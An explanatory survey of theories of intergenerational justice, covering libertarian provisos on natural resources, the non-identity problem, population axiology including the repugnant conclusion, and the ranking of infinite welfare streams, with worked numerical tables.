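Taken literally, Locke's condition seems to forbid anyone to own anything scarce. *Contractarian Approaches to Intergenerational Justice* (Weikard 1997) illustrates this problem, which Nozick had noticed, with people picking unowned apples. If there are more people than apples, whoever takes the last apple leaves none for others and breaks the condition. The person who takes the second-last apple then leaves nothing that anyone else may take, so she breaks it too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier apple, back to the first. Future generations make the problem worse, because a resource that is plentiful for the living may be scarce for everyone who will ever want it.

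Nozick therefore weakened the condition. Roughly, people may take scarce things if nobody ends up worse off than before anyone took them. Nozick thought a market economy compensates those born too late to claim land, because they can still buy what others grow and make on it.

Tideman and Vallentyne (2001) object in *Left-Libertarianism and Global Justice* that Nozick's proviso requires little or no compensation, because people would be very poor if nobody could own natural resources. Suppose everyone would have a welfare level of 2 without private land, and private land produces enough for everyone to reach 10. The owners satisfy the proviso if they leave the landless at 2 and keep the whole gain, although other arrangements would produce nearly as much and share it. Tideman and Vallentyne would let people claim natural resources if they pay the competitive market rent, and would divide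 that rent on egalitarian lines.

These libertarian principles assume a single generation. If there are several generations, the living could share out the rent from an oil well and spend it, leaving their successors an empty well. Hartwick's rule would require the living to invest the rent instead.

Some libertarians reject any proviso. Narveson, in *Duties to, and Rights of, Future Generations*, argues that we owe future people nothing, because they exist only if we choose to have children and cannot make agreements with us. He thinks parents will provide for posterity out of affection, as each generation looks after the next. Steiner and Vallentyne answer that, without a proviso, someone who destroyed the whole world before others could claim any of it would do them no injustice.

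A proviso could instead require a *decent share*, meaning enough for a minimally adequate life. This has the same weakness as the sufficiency view, since it would let one person devastate all natural resources except what others need to get by, even if those resources could give everyone a wonderful life. The philosopher A. John Simmons asks for more, requiring that newcomers be able to earn a living and run their own lives without depending on others.

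Steiner and Vallentyne are left-libertarians because they defend an *equal share*. They argue that nobody made the natural resources, so everyone has an equal claim to the opportunity to use them. Dennis (2014), in *Property Rights, Future Generations and the Destruction and Degradation of Natural Resources*, imagines sailors shipwrecked on an empty island. The currents wash one of them, Roberta, ashore two days before the others, and by the time they arrive she has fenced off and sown a quarter of the island. She may deserve something for her work, but she arrived first by luck, and later generations never get that chance.

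The forest in Spend shows how far these versions differ. The first generation cut it down and left bare ground, and the third generation has a welfare level of 4.

| Version | What people must leave | Verdict on the felled forest |
|---|---|---|
| No proviso | Nothing | Just |
| Nozick's | Enough that nobody is worse off than without private ownership | Just if later people would have lived no better without it |
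| Decent share | Enough for an adequate life | Just if a life at 4 is adequate |
| Equal share | Opportunities as valuable as their own | Unjust unless they left something to make up for it |

### Using without owning

Locke's condition limits what people may own. The philosopher Eric Mack showed a problem with most libertarians' further assumption that anyone may use unowned things freely. Suppose people form a ring around a woman without touching her or claiming the ground they stand on. She cannot leave without pushing through them, which would violate their rights over their own bodies. If they may stand wherever they like, she has to stay where she is.

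Mack concluded that people may not use things in ways that severely disable others from acting in the world. Steiner and Vallentyne accept that use needs a limit, but they would set it at an equal share. They give the example of a man who claims no property but wrecks land and rivers on a massive scale, which a proviso that limits only ownership would not prohibit.

They also keep the limit on ownership. Someone might claim the whole world except a small plot around every other person, and then use only a corner that nobody else wants. His use would harm no one, but his ownership would trap the others, because they would need his permission to go anywhere. The limit on use matters more between distant generations, because the dead no longer keep anyone off their land, but the oil they burned is no longer available.

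### What later people would otherwise have had

Any libertarian principle that forbids making others worse off needs a baseline for comparison. Gosseries considers three. Later people might be entitled to at least what the first humans had, what they themselves would have had if no earlier generation had changed the world, or what they would have had if the present generation alone had not changed it.

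Suppose the resources the first humans found were worth 10 units and natural cooling has since reduced their value to 8. In one history, earlier generations added so much knowledge, farmland and equipment that the present generation inherited 50. In the other, earlier generations were wasteful and the present generation inherited 6. The population stays the same.

| Baseline | If the present generation inherited 50 | If it inherited 6 |
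|---|---|---|
| What the first humans had | It may use up 40 | It must add 4 |
| No earlier generations | It may use up 42 | It must add 2 |
| Without the present generation alone | It may use up nothing | It need not add anything |

The first two baselines let a rich generation squander nearly everything its predecessors built. Richard Arneson's version, under which each generation must get the equivalent of a "per capita share of unimproved, undegraded land", has a similar result. The first two baselines also require a generation with wasteful ancestors to repair damage it did not cause. Gosseries asks why that generation should have to repair the damage when it is no more responsible for it than its successors are.

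The third baseline avoids both results. It permits saving without requiring it and forbids dissaving, except that the living need not make up for a decline that nature or earlier generations have already set in motion. For example, if we inherited 50 and our ancestors' emissions alone will make the climate 5 units worse for our successors, we may leave them 45.

Dennis would narrow this exception. He agrees that a living person is not guilty of what her ancestors did. But he thinks that if she inherited wealth they made by damaging the climate, and they never paid for the damage, she should pay for it out of that wealth, just as someone who inherits stolen goods has to return them. In the example, much of the 50 may have come from burning coal, so we might have to make up the 5 units after all.

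The philosopher David Gauthier proposed another version of the proviso, which forbids people to better their own position through interaction that worsens someone else's. Weikard explains it with a woman and a man who live by fishing on the same river. The woman, who lives upstream, dumps her waste in the water and kills some of the man's fish. If they have no dealings, she does not break the proviso, since she would be just as well off if he lived elsewhere. If they trade fish for corn, his smaller catch gets her better terms, so she owes him compensation.

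Harm between generations also goes only one way. On this test we would owe nothing to people with whom we never deal, so Gauthier relies on the overlap between generations to make the proviso apply. Weikard objects that the test is circular. The waste imposes a cost on the man downstream only if he has a right to clean water. If the woman has a right to dump waste, stopping her imposes a cost on her. The economist Ronald Coase made this point about pollution in 1960, and it means we have to know who owns what before we can apply Gauthier's proviso.

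### Dividing the world equally

Steiner and Vallentyne ask whether each person gets an equal share, which avoids having to ask what would have happened in someone's absence. They assume a finite number of people whose existence is certain.

Suppose that 10 people live first and 20 live after them, and that natural resources are worth 90 units. If the value is divided equally by person, each may use up 3 units, so the first generation may use up a third of the total. Gosseries had tentatively suggested dividing by generation instead, which would allow each generation half, or 4.5 units for each member of the first and 2.25 for each member of the second. Dividing by person is more plausible, since being born into a large generation seems a poor reason for having a smaller claim.

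Now suppose that the first 10 people are still alive when the other 20 arrive. Until then, each may hold resources worth 9 units, as long as he does not degrade them. Afterwards a fair share is 3, so he has to give up the other 6 or pay for them. If he has already burned 5 of his 9 units, he has only 4 left to hand over and owes another 2. (The newcomers in this example have no parents, but Steiner and Vallentyne think parents should provide the shares of children they chose to have.) A right-libertarian may complain that this turns ownership into a lease that covers less as more people arrive. That seems acceptable for land and oil, which nobody made, and the rule does not apply to what people have made themselves.

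In another of Steiner and Vallentyne's cases, only two people exist, one after the other, in a world that is growing colder from natural causes. The only resources are warmth and 100 units of oil. Both people think that living in the earlier warmth with no oil is just as good as living in the later cold with all 100 units. Steiner and Vallentyne conclude that the first person has to leave all the oil. They report that Gosseries's reading would let the first person burn 50 units and leave 50, because he did not cause the cold and owes nothing for it.

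They reply with a parallel case of two people on neighbouring islands. The first island is richer and lies upstream, and 100 fish swimming past it would exactly make up for the second island's poverty if they all reached the second island. It would be unfair for the person on the richer island to take 50, even though he did not make the other island poor. Fairness depends on the total value of what each person has to use, whether people or nature caused the difference.

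Gosseries's third baseline does not imply an even split of the oil either. If the first person had never lived, the second would have had all 100 units, so the baseline requires the first to leave 100 units or something equally valuable. This can be stricter than equal division. If 20 units were enough to make up for the cold, equal division would let the first person burn 40 and leave 60, but the baseline would still require 100.

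### No duty to save

If it would take 150 units of oil to make up for the cold, the first person would still owe only the 100 that exist. The equal-share proviso limits what he may take from the common stock, but it does not oblige him to work for the second person's benefit. A luck egalitarian, who thinks we should save for successors who face an earthquake, might ask him to do more.

For the same reason, Steiner and Vallentyne reject any principle like Rawls's just savings principle. Self-ownership gives nobody a claim to another person's labour, and a concern for equality is no reason to make others better off than oneself. They acknowledge that Rawls required saving only until just institutions were secure, but they still think it implausible that justice would require the worst-off people in history to make sacrifices for people who will live better.

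A poor society may therefore stay poor, as under maximin. Unlike maximin, which ranks saving by the poor as worse, libertarian principles let people save for their children if they wish. But if nobody has to save, later people's rights may go unprotected, because enforcing them takes courts and police that a very poor society may not be able to afford.

### Bequests and gifts

Most people who save for posterity leave property to particular heirs. Right-libertarians have usually held that the dead have a right to have their wills respected, but that the unborn have no rights. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that the dead have no rights either, because they can no longer choose or experience anything. They therefore treat whatever a person still owns at death as abandoned property, which joins the natural resources that everyone may share.

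In practice, people can largely avoid this by acting earlier. A man can give his daughter the right to own his car from the moment he dies. Unlike an ordinary will, this gift binds him at once, so he may no longer sell or destroy the car.

Whether justice limits gifts between living people depends on what must be shared equally. Steiner and Vallentyne describe three possibilities and do not choose between them.

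- If only natural resources count, people may give away as much as they like, because a gift does not reduce anyone's starting share of nature.
- If things people have made count as well, a gift that gives someone more than an equal start is open to tax when others have less.
- If people's own abilities and bodies also count, someone born with few talents may receive more than others before any tax is due, and even the gift of a kidney can upset equality.

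The tax would be set at whatever rate most helps those who start with less. That rate would usually be below 100%, because a full tax would remove much of the reason to build up wealth that others could share.

Under the first possibility, what later generations are owed depends on whether an owner gives his property away before he dies, which seems odd. If a factory owner gives his factory to his son the day before he dies, the son may run it down, apart from the natural resources in it. If the owner dies still owning the factory, it joins the common stock, and whoever takes it over has to leave a fair share for others.

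### Making up for what we use

Nobody has to leave an equal share of each resource. Someone who uses less than her share of water may use more oil, and better soil or a new factory can make up for burned oil to the extent that others can use the soil or factory. Steiner and Vallentyne suspect that people today use far more than their share of natural resources. But they also speculate that later people will, on average, start out at least as well off as people today, because they will inherit so much knowledge and technology. If so, there are individual injustices towards future people but no widespread injustice.

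Libertarians hold that individuals owe duties to individuals, so it is awkward for them to defend using up resources by appealing to an average across people. The engineer who invents a better battery is rarely the person who heats an outdoor pool all winter. Dennis insists that one person's gifts to posterity do not entitle another to use up more. He would tax whatever reduces the inheritance of later generations, spend the money on things like carbon storage, research and education, and ban damage that no payment could compensate for.

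Brätland would call this tax theft. A left-libertarian can answer that the tax takes nobody's labour, because the taxpayer is paying for oil that was never wholly his. This is a good answer when the tax matches the value of the oil, but it would not justify taxing people to make future generations richer.

### When the shares become tiny

Suppose again that resources are worth 90 units and that each generation has 10 people. With two generations, each person may use up 4.5 units. With a thousand generations, each person's share is 0.009 units, and if the generations never end, the share is zero.

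A partial reply is that the limit applies only to using things up. Each generation can farm a field and pass it on in good condition. The reply doesn't cover oil, which is used up when it is burned.

Another reply changes the rule so that nobody needs to know how many generations will follow. Michael Otsuka requires the members of each generation to leave resources at least as valuable as those they acquired, and Dennis requires each generation to pass on a stock as useful as its own. In Solow's economy, people could meet this standard by building enough capital to make up for the oil they burned. They would have a duty to replace what they used, but no duty to save. The rule is less clear when the population grows, a case Dennis sets aside. If 10 people pass on 90 units to 20, the total is intact but each person's share falls from 9 to 4.5.

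Eric Roark suggests an exception for cases where equal shares would leave everyone with a life not worth having. People may then use enough to make their own lives worth living, even if others get much less. This avoids an absurd demand on living people, but it abandons equality when resources are scarcest.

Equal division between generations can forbid people to use a resource long before their shares reach zero. Mazor (2022), in *On environmental justice, Part II*, imagines a canyon that contains 1,500 gold nuggets. Mining would destroy its beauty, which is worth 500 nuggets to each person who can enjoy it. If Al will have one successor, Bea, he may mine the canyon after enjoying the view, provided he leaves her 1,000 nuggets. The view and the remaining 500 nuggets give him the equivalent of 1,000 as well. With four successors, the view is worth a total of 2,000 nuggets to them, which is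 more than the gold, so he may not mine at all.

Over a thousand years, equal division could rule out mining even a very plain canyon. Mazor shows that it would require poor Americans living around 1900 to leave such a canyon intact so that much richer people could later get modest enjoyment from it, even if its gold could save the lives of a hundred destitute miners. Defenders of equal division can reply that those Americans also built schools and factories for their successors, who discovered new natural resources. Mazor accepts that this could justify the mining, but thinks a deeper problem remains.

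Mazor's example is 200 units of manna, an all-purpose good, to be divided between two people. Adam will die unless he gets 120, while Ben is talented and already rich. Equal division gives each 100, and Adam dies. Mazor would therefore treat equal shares as a starting point and depart from them when doing so would relieve serious disadvantage. Left-libertarians who count people's own abilities in the shares could also give Adam more, since his talents are worth less than Ben's. Both approaches move the theory closer to the priority view.

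### Resources nobody can value

To divide resources equally across time, we have to know what they will be worth, and Narveson thinks we cannot know this. He doubts that anyone will drive a petrol car in 2433, and points out that producers in Canada now profit from oil sands that were uneconomic fifty years earlier. If later people have better sources of energy, leaving them oil would do them little good.

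This ignorance is a poor reason to leave them nothing, because resources can also become more valuable. Varden recalls Locke's example of iron. Before people knew about it, a mountain full of ore was worth no more to them than any other mountain. And some losses, such as a ruined climate, would matter under almost any technology we can imagine.

Mazor adds that if we refused to guess what later people will value, we would have to protect an ordinary rock as carefully as the Grand Canyon. Courts and executors already make their best guesses when they divide estates among heirs who are small children or not yet born. One common test for dividing different kinds of goods is that nobody should prefer another person's share to their own. Dennis would compensate later people with things useful for almost any way of life, such as medical knowledge and education. He admits that any tax would rest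 on rough estimates but thinks charging nothing would be a larger error.

Varden's own objection is harder to answer with better estimates. Suppose a geologist finds oil under a farmer's land. The find changes what an equal share is, so the farmer may have to give up most of his fields, although he has done nothing. The geologist may have to disclose her discovery, the product of her own labour, so that others can work out their shares. One person's choice of research can thus change how much property everyone else may keep, even though the proviso was supposed to protect people from depending on one another's will.

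The same problem arises between generations, because a later discovery can change whether people who have since died took more than their share. If chemists in 2200 find a use for a mineral that we throw away, we will turn out to have taken more than ours. A left-libertarian can reply that justice requires us to leave what is fair on the best evidence we have now. On this view, we are not to blame for throwing the mineral away if nobody could have foreseen its use, but the people of 2200 will still have less than an equal share.

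## When the choice decides who and how many will live

The examples so far have assumed that the same people will live in 2200 whatever we do now. But our choices help determine who will live then and how many, and some principles work much better than others when we take this into account.

### A policy that changes who is born

In *The Non-Identity Problem*, Parfit (1984) argued that who we are depends on when our parents conceived us. If they had waited a month, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different child. Anything that changes when couples meet or conceive therefore changes who will exist. Parfit doubted that many of us would have been born if nobody had invented railways and cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more recent example, the European Commission's finding that more than a million babies may owe their existence to the Erasmus student exchange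 programme.

Resource policies have the same effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case of Parfit's in which a community can either conserve or deplete its resources. Depletion makes life slightly better for about two centuries and much worse afterwards. The table gives illustrative welfare levels for the two policies, with equal numbers of people in each column.

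| Policy | People now alive | People of the next two centuries | People after that |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Conserve | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Deplete | 11 | 11 | 4 |

Suppose a life is worth living if its welfare is above zero. The people in the last column under Deplete, who live at 4, then have lives worth living. If the community had conserved its resources, they would never have existed, and other people would have lived at 10 in their place. So Deplete is not worse for them or for anyone before them. On the person-affecting view, which Parfit summed up as "what is bad must be bad for someone", there is nothing wrong with Deplete. Almost everyone thinks there is something wrong with it, and this conflict is the non-identity problem.

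Crespi, in *The Fatal Flaw of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argues that any significant policy eventually replaces everyone who would otherwise have been born. Cost-benefit analysts add up what people would pay to get a policy's benefits or avoid its burdens, and assume the same people will exist with or without it. If they dropped that assumption, Crespi argues, every option would seem to bring massive benefits of very uncertain size, because everyone born under it would otherwise never have existed. This is a serious problem for anyone who measures a policy by each person's gains and losses, but much less so for someone who compares the welfare of whoever would live under each policy.

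Parfit also separated choices that change only who will live from choices that change how many people will live. He imagined a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child now, although she could give a child a better start if she waited. If she waited, she would have a different child, but still one child. A couple deciding whether to have a third child, by contrast, are choosing how many people will live. Most large policies change both who will live and how many, but the two effects raise different problems, so it helps to begin with cases in which the number stays the same.

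### Which principles need a victim

Utilitarianism, maximin and strict egalitarianism all favour Conserve, whether or not the people in the last column are the same under both policies. Conserve has the larger total when one person from each column is counted (30 against 26), the higher minimum (10 against 4) and the smaller gap (0 against 7). Meyer and Roser (2009) point out in *Enough for the Future* that strict egalitarians' position on levelling down already commits them to giving up the person-affecting view.

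Rawls never discussed the problem, but his savings principle concerns whether later people will have just institutions, which we can judge without knowing who they will be.

Principles based on rights or harm face a more serious problem. Nozick's proviso forbids leaving people worse off than they would have been without private ownership, but without private ownership those people would not exist. The baseline of what later people would have had without the present generation fails in the same way, because they would not exist without us. Even the equal-share proviso, as Steiner and Vallentyne word it, rules out only actions that adversely affect someone who is left with less than an equal share. Steiner and Vallentyne mostly avoid the difficulty by assuming that nothing we do affects who will exist.

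Some philosophers accept that Deplete wrongs nobody. David Boonin suggests that we find this hard to believe because low welfare is usually a sign that someone has been made worse off, and we forget that in these unusual cases it is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that philosophers have kept the distinction between being badly off and being made worse off clearly in mind since Parfit drew it, and most of them still think depletion is wrong. David Heyd points out that a policy that changes who is born may also harm people whose existence does not depend on it. For example, someone who buries broken glass before conceiving a child may injure a neighbour's child. This point applies to many harms in the near future but very few in the distant future, when everyone's existence will depend on the policy.

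The non-identity problem has also entered debates about actual resources. Behnam Taebi argued that we owe it to future generations to limit uranium mining and recycle nuclear fuel. Pronskikh (2024), in *The Ethical Aspects of Choosing a Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, uses the problem to argue against this conclusion. But the same reasoning would excuse almost any damage to the distant future, as long as the resulting lives were worth living, so it seems more sensible to doubt the reasoning than to use it to justify depleting uranium.

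### Harm as falling below a threshold

The main response redefines harm. Normally, an act harms a person if it makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been. On the threshold view, an act harms a person if it leaves her below a certain level of welfare, whether it pushed her below that level or brought her into existence there. If the threshold is 8, Deplete harms everyone in the last column because they live at 4, which is worse than they ought to live, even though they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Someone who believes in rights can then say that Deplete violates these people's rights.

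The philosopher Seana Shiffrin gives an example of harm that does not leave its victim worse off overall. If someone drops a gold bar on your head as a present, you have been harmed even if the gold more than makes up for the injury.

Critics reply that people who are glad to be alive would waive any right against the act that created them. But being glad of an outcome does not show that nobody did wrong. Suppose an airline clerk refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The man may be glad he missed the flight, but the clerk still violated his rights.

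A more serious difficulty is where to put the threshold. If it is 8, then everyone who had a child in a society living at 5 harmed that child, which would probably condemn most parents in history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sharper case: an enslaved couple with no hope of escape have a child who will also be a slave. It is hard to believe that the parents do wrong, though slavery is surely below any decent threshold. Some philosophers therefore use a particularly low threshold for bringing people into existence. But if we lower it to 3, Deplete no longer harms anyone.

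The threshold view also does not count losses above the line as harms. If Conserve would give distant people 20 and Deplete would give them 9, Deplete harms nobody, because nobody falls below 8. The view even implies that stealing a rich man's spare car does not harm him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers a combined definition, on which an act harms a person if it either leaves her below the threshold or makes her worse off than she would otherwise have been.

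The combined definition gives the right answer about the car, but it conflicts with Parfit's No-Difference View, the claim that what we should do does not depend on whether our choice also determines who will exist. Parfit imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same disability in the same number of children. One treats fetuses during pregnancy. The other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that they have different, healthy children. Parfit thought that if the government can afford only one programme, it should not matter which. Under the combined definition, cancelling either programme leaves children below the threshold, but cancelling the treatment also makes them worse off than they would have been. The treatment therefore seems to have the stronger claim, unless we say that making children worse off adds nothing to the harm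 of leaving them below the threshold.

Another repair compares how well off people are under a shared description, whoever they turn out to be. Under Deplete, "the people after that" live at a level of 4 instead of 10, so the policy is worse for whoever fits the description. Parfit had considered this and set it aside, because no familiar moral principle lets us conclude from that shorthand that the community has acted wrongly. The repair gives the right verdicts, but it seems to do so by comparing outcomes regardless of who is in them, as utilitarians already do.

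### Ten people or thirty

Principles that ignore people's identities lose their advantage when the number of people also varies. Suppose we can bring about either 10 people with a welfare of 8 each or 30 people with a welfare of 3 each.

Maximizing total welfare and maximizing average welfare are equivalent when the population is fixed, but not when the choice affects its size. The total view ranks outcomes by the number of people, n, multiplied by their average welfare, w. The average view ranks them by w alone. A third theory, the critical-level view, subtracts a fixed amount, α (alpha), from each person's welfare before summing, which gives n(w − α). The table uses an α of 2 and, as before, the square root of welfare for the priority view.

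| Principle | 10 people at 8 | 30 people at 3 | Better population |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Total | 80 | 90 | 30 people |
| Average | 8 | 3 | 10 people |
| Critical level of 2 | 60 | 30 | 10 people |
| Maximin | 8 | 3 | 10 people |
| Priority view | 28.3 | 52.0 | 30 people |
| Strict equality (gap) | 0 | 0 | Neither |

The priority view favours the larger population even more strongly than the total view does, although its purpose is to help the badly off. The square root shrinks high levels of welfare more than low ones, which gives many modest lives more weight relative to fewer very good ones. If we used −1/w instead, the smaller population would have the higher total (−1.25 against −10), but every additional life would lower the total, however happy it was. When the population is fixed, the choice between these functions affects only how much priority the worse off receive, but when its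 size varies, the choice can also determine whether adding a good life is an improvement.

### The repugnant conclusion

The total view ranks 30 people at 3 above 10 people at 8. It also ranks 8,001 people at 0.01 above those 10, since their total is 80.01 rather than 80. For any population with excellent lives, it ranks some much larger population higher, even though everyone in the larger one has a life barely worth living. Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016), he compared the larger population to a vast heap of bottles that each hold only a drop of milk but together contain more than a few full ones.

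Rejecting the total view is not enough to escape it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out an argument that reaches it in small steps, which we can follow with numbers:

1. Begin with 10 people at 8.
2. Add 10 people at 2, without affecting the first 10. Their lives are worth living, so this does not seem to make things worse.
3. Replace this population with 20 people at 5.5. The total, the average and the minimum are all higher, and there is no inequality, so this seems better.
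4. Add 20 people at 1, and then replace everyone with 40 people at 3.5.

Each round produces a larger population with worse lives, and enough rounds lead to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. If no step makes things worse and some make them better, the last population is better than the first.

Some philosophers accept this conclusion and think it seems repugnant only because we cannot imagine how much good billions of slightly happy lives contain. Parfit replied that we do not need to imagine a large number to understand the belief that *no* number of such lives would be enough.

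Parfit preferred to attack the chain of reasoning. If three populations are ranked on a single precise scale, and the second is not worse than the first while the third is better than the second, the third must be better than the first. Parfit thought many comparisons are too imprecise for this inference. Being a fairly successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, and being a doctor no worse than being a slightly more successful writer, yet the less successful writer clearly has the worse career of the two writers. If populations are like careers, we can accept that each population in the chain is not worse than the one before and still deny that the last is better than the first. Parfit could then hold that enough excellent lives are better than any number of much poorer ones, even though every life worth living adds some value.

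This account is reasonable for careers, but it is harder to call the comparison in the third step above imprecise, because everything that seems to matter improves. The reply therefore depends on the second step, and on the claim that adding people with modest lives can't be compared exactly with not adding them.

### The cost of a critical level

The critical-level view avoids the original repugnant conclusion. If α is 2, lives at 0.01 count as losses, so no number of them can be better than 10 people at 8. But 6,001 people at 2.01 would be better than those 10 people, since their score is 60.01 rather than 60. This result is easier to accept if a life at 2 is reasonably good.

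The view implies that adding some lives worth living makes the world worse. Adding 100 people at 1 lowers the score by 100, while adding 10 people at −5, whose lives are worse than nothing, lowers it by only 70. It is therefore better, on this view, to create the 10 miserable people than the 100 whose lives are worth living. Gustaf Arrhenius called this the sadistic conclusion. Parfit thought the name unfair, since supporters of the view would regret that any of these people existed, but he could not see how the view could be true.

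According to Greaves's *Population axiology*, a low critical level permits something close to the repugnant conclusion, but a high one makes the sadistic conclusion worse. In another version of the view, lives between zero and the critical level neither add value nor subtract it. Parfit objected that it would then be no worse if people in that range had lives barely worth living instead of nearly good ones.

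### When a happy person counts as a loss

The average view and maximin avoid the repugnant conclusion, but they go wrong in cases that seem simpler. Suppose 10 people live at welfare level 8, and an eleventh could live at level 7 without affecting them. Her life would be good and she would be glad to have it. But the average would fall to about 7.9 and the minimum to 7, so both principles imply that her existence makes the outcome worse.

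Under maximin, the loss is as large as if everyone had dropped to 7. Both principles also rank a world with one person at 8.1 above a world with ten billion people at 8.

The average view leads to the sadistic conclusion as well. Adding 10 people at 6 to our original 10 lowers the average to 7, whereas adding one person at −1 lowers it only to 7.2. And if everyone alive were in torment at −10, adding more people at −9 would raise the average and so count as an improvement. Maximin avoids this mistake but still ranks the addition as neutral, since the minimum stays at −10.

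These rankings also have odd implications because they cover everyone who ever lives. On the average view, whether it is good to have a child depends partly on how happy the ancient Romans were. Under maximin, the worst life in history may already have been lived, in which case nothing we do for anyone else affects the ranking. We could count only present and future people, but then the ranking of the same two histories would depend on when we made it.

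Parfit hoped that someone would find a better theory, which he called Theory X. Greaves explains that the search has been difficult because of several proofs. Each takes a short list of conditions that seem compelling, such as avoiding both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions, and shows that no ranking of populations can meet them all. Accepting the repugnant conclusion is one way out of all these proofs at once, which is a better argument for the total view than most of its critics acknowledge. Rights theorists cannot ignore the proofs, because Arrhenius derived similar results about what people ought to choose, without assuming anything about which outcomes are better.

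### Who provides for a new person

Libertarians do not rank populations, but they do need to know what a growing population does to everyone's share of natural resources. Steiner and Vallentyne consider two people who share resources worth 60 units, so each has a right to 30. One of them then chooses to have a child. (The child arrives as an adult, which keeps the example simple.)

Steiner and Vallentyne argue that the parent cannot insist on dividing the 60 units into three shares of 20. If he had used up 20 of his 30 units, he could not demand half of the remaining 40, because he had a right to an equal *initial* share and would already have used most of it. Having a child is also his choice, so it cannot reduce what the other person is entitled to. It cannot reduce the child's entitlement either, since she has the same claim as anyone else. He therefore owes her his own 30 units.

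| What happens | First person | Second person | Newcomer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nobody arrives | 30 | 30 | – |
| A third person arrives by natural forces | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| The first person has a child | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If the parent is dead or too poor to provide the share, the duty passes to everyone else, because the child keeps her claim even if her parent cannot meet it.

The child's claim doesn't depend on showing that she would have been better off unborn. An equal share works like the threshold in the repaired definition of harm, and it raises the same question of why someone can complain about an arrangement to which she owes her existence. The result is also severe for parents, who could end up with no natural resources. They could fairly reply that their children will grow the food and staff the hospitals that childless people also rely on. That might justify sharing some of the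 cost, but it wouldn't show that people may have as many children as they like at others' expense.

### Whether there must be descendants

In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit asks us to imagine that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that would leave them unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life, and human history ends when they die. He asks whether this would be bad and whether they would have acted wrongly.

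The principles differ when a last generation of 10 people, each at welfare level 8, could have 10 children without lowering their own welfare. The table shows whether having the children would make the outcome better under each principle.

| Principle | Children at 7 | Children at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | Better | Better |
| Average | Worse | Better |
| Critical level of 2 | Better | Better |
| Maximin | Worse | No difference |
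| Strict equality | Worse | Worse |
| Priority view (square root) | Better | Better |
| Sufficiency (shortfalls below 8) | Worse | No difference |

On the total view, people have a reason to have happy children, and extinction would be an enormous loss if most future lives would be good. In Parfit's case, the extra welfare in the thousand-year lives would count against this loss, but a long enough future would outweigh it. Maximin never gives humanity a reason to continue, since new people can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. A strict egalitarian can say that an empty world has no inequality, which is one more reason to combine equality with other values. The sufficiency view, if it counts only shortfalls, gives no reason to prefer a future full of flourishing people to an empty one.

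Rawls's savings principle covers what each generation should leave its successors, but not whether it should have any. Steiner and Vallentyne deny that justice includes a duty to have children. Someone who never exists has no rights, so not creating her cannot wrong her, and people normally don't owe it to anyone else to have children. On their view, extinction would therefore be just if it happened because people freely chose not to have children, but not if it happened because someone released a poison, which would violate the rights of everyone it killed.

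Many people share the libertarian verdict about having children. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, defines the procreation asymmetry as the view that we are not morally required to create people just because they would be happy, but are required not to create miserable people. Narveson expressed the first half by saying that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

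Neutrality is hard to state consistently. John Broome pointed out that if adding a person at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 are each as good as adding nobody, then the two additions must be equally good. But living at 100 is better for her. Some philosophers reply that populations with different members cannot be compared at all. Greaves objects that we could not then call a future of bliss better than a future of torment if different people lived in each.

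Other explanations of why extinction would be bad concern the people already alive. Samuel Scheffler argues that many of our projects and attachments presuppose that others will come after us. A scientist working on a cure that will take a century would have little reason to continue if she knew that nobody would be alive to use it. On his account, the prospect of extinction damages our ability to value what we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the respect we may owe to what our predecessors left us extends to our contemporaries' projects for the future, so we should not wilfully destroy the conditions those projects depend on.

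Scheffler's argument explains why most of us would be dismayed to learn that humanity was ending, without making claims on behalf of people who may never exist. But it depends on people knowing that the end is coming and caring about it. If Parfit's thousand-year-olds were content to be the last, or if a painless extinction came without warning, the prospect would not make anyone's life worse.

Catriona McKinnon fills part of this gap. She argues that creating or speeding up something that could cause extinction is bad even if extinction never happens, because it undermines human security by threatening the goods people need for lives of value. A government that built a doomsday weapon would therefore wrong people now alive, even if nobody ever used it. The thousand-year-olds, however, threaten nobody's security. Anyone who still thinks their choice would be terrible has to appeal to the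 value of the lives that would never be lived, as the total view does, or to the value of human history continuing.

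## Ranking futures that never end

Nobody knows which generation will be the last, so economists often assume, as Ramsey did, that the generations never end. Several of the principles fail under that assumption.

Suppose three of the policies continue without end. Under Hold, every generation has a welfare level of 10. Under Save, the first generation has 7 and all later ones have 12. Under Spend, the first has 14 and all later ones have 8. All three totals are infinite, so a utilitarian who adds up welfare cannot rank the policies, although every generation after the first is 4 units better off under Save than under Spend. Ramsey's method of adding up shortfalls from Bliss helps only with streams that approach Bliss quickly enough.

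Maximin has a different problem because an endless future may have no worst-off generation. In the stream (1, 1/2, 1/3, …), welfare falls towards zero but never reaches it, so every generation is better off than the next. Ranking streams by the level they approach would tie this one with (2, 1, 2/3, …), which also approaches 0, even though every generation in the second stream is twice as well off. Leximin cannot compare the two streams, because it starts with their lowest entries and neither has one.

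Better arithmetic would solve only part of this problem, because two requirements that hardly anyone would question in a future with three generations conflict when there are infinitely many.

### Anonymity against Pareto

Let x(t) be the welfare of generation t in stream x. The two requirements, or axioms, are:

- **Pareto:** if x(t) ≥ y(t) for every t, and x(t) > y(t) for at least one t, then x is better than y.
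- **Anonymity:** if swapping the welfare of two generations turns x into y, then x and y are equally good.

We can rearrange any finite number of generations by repeating such swaps. The conflict arises if we may also rearrange infinitely many at once. Take the stream (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …) and raise the second generation from 0 to 1, which gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …). This is an improvement by the Pareto principle. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so we can turn either into the other by changing the order. If order never mattered, the two streams would be equally good.

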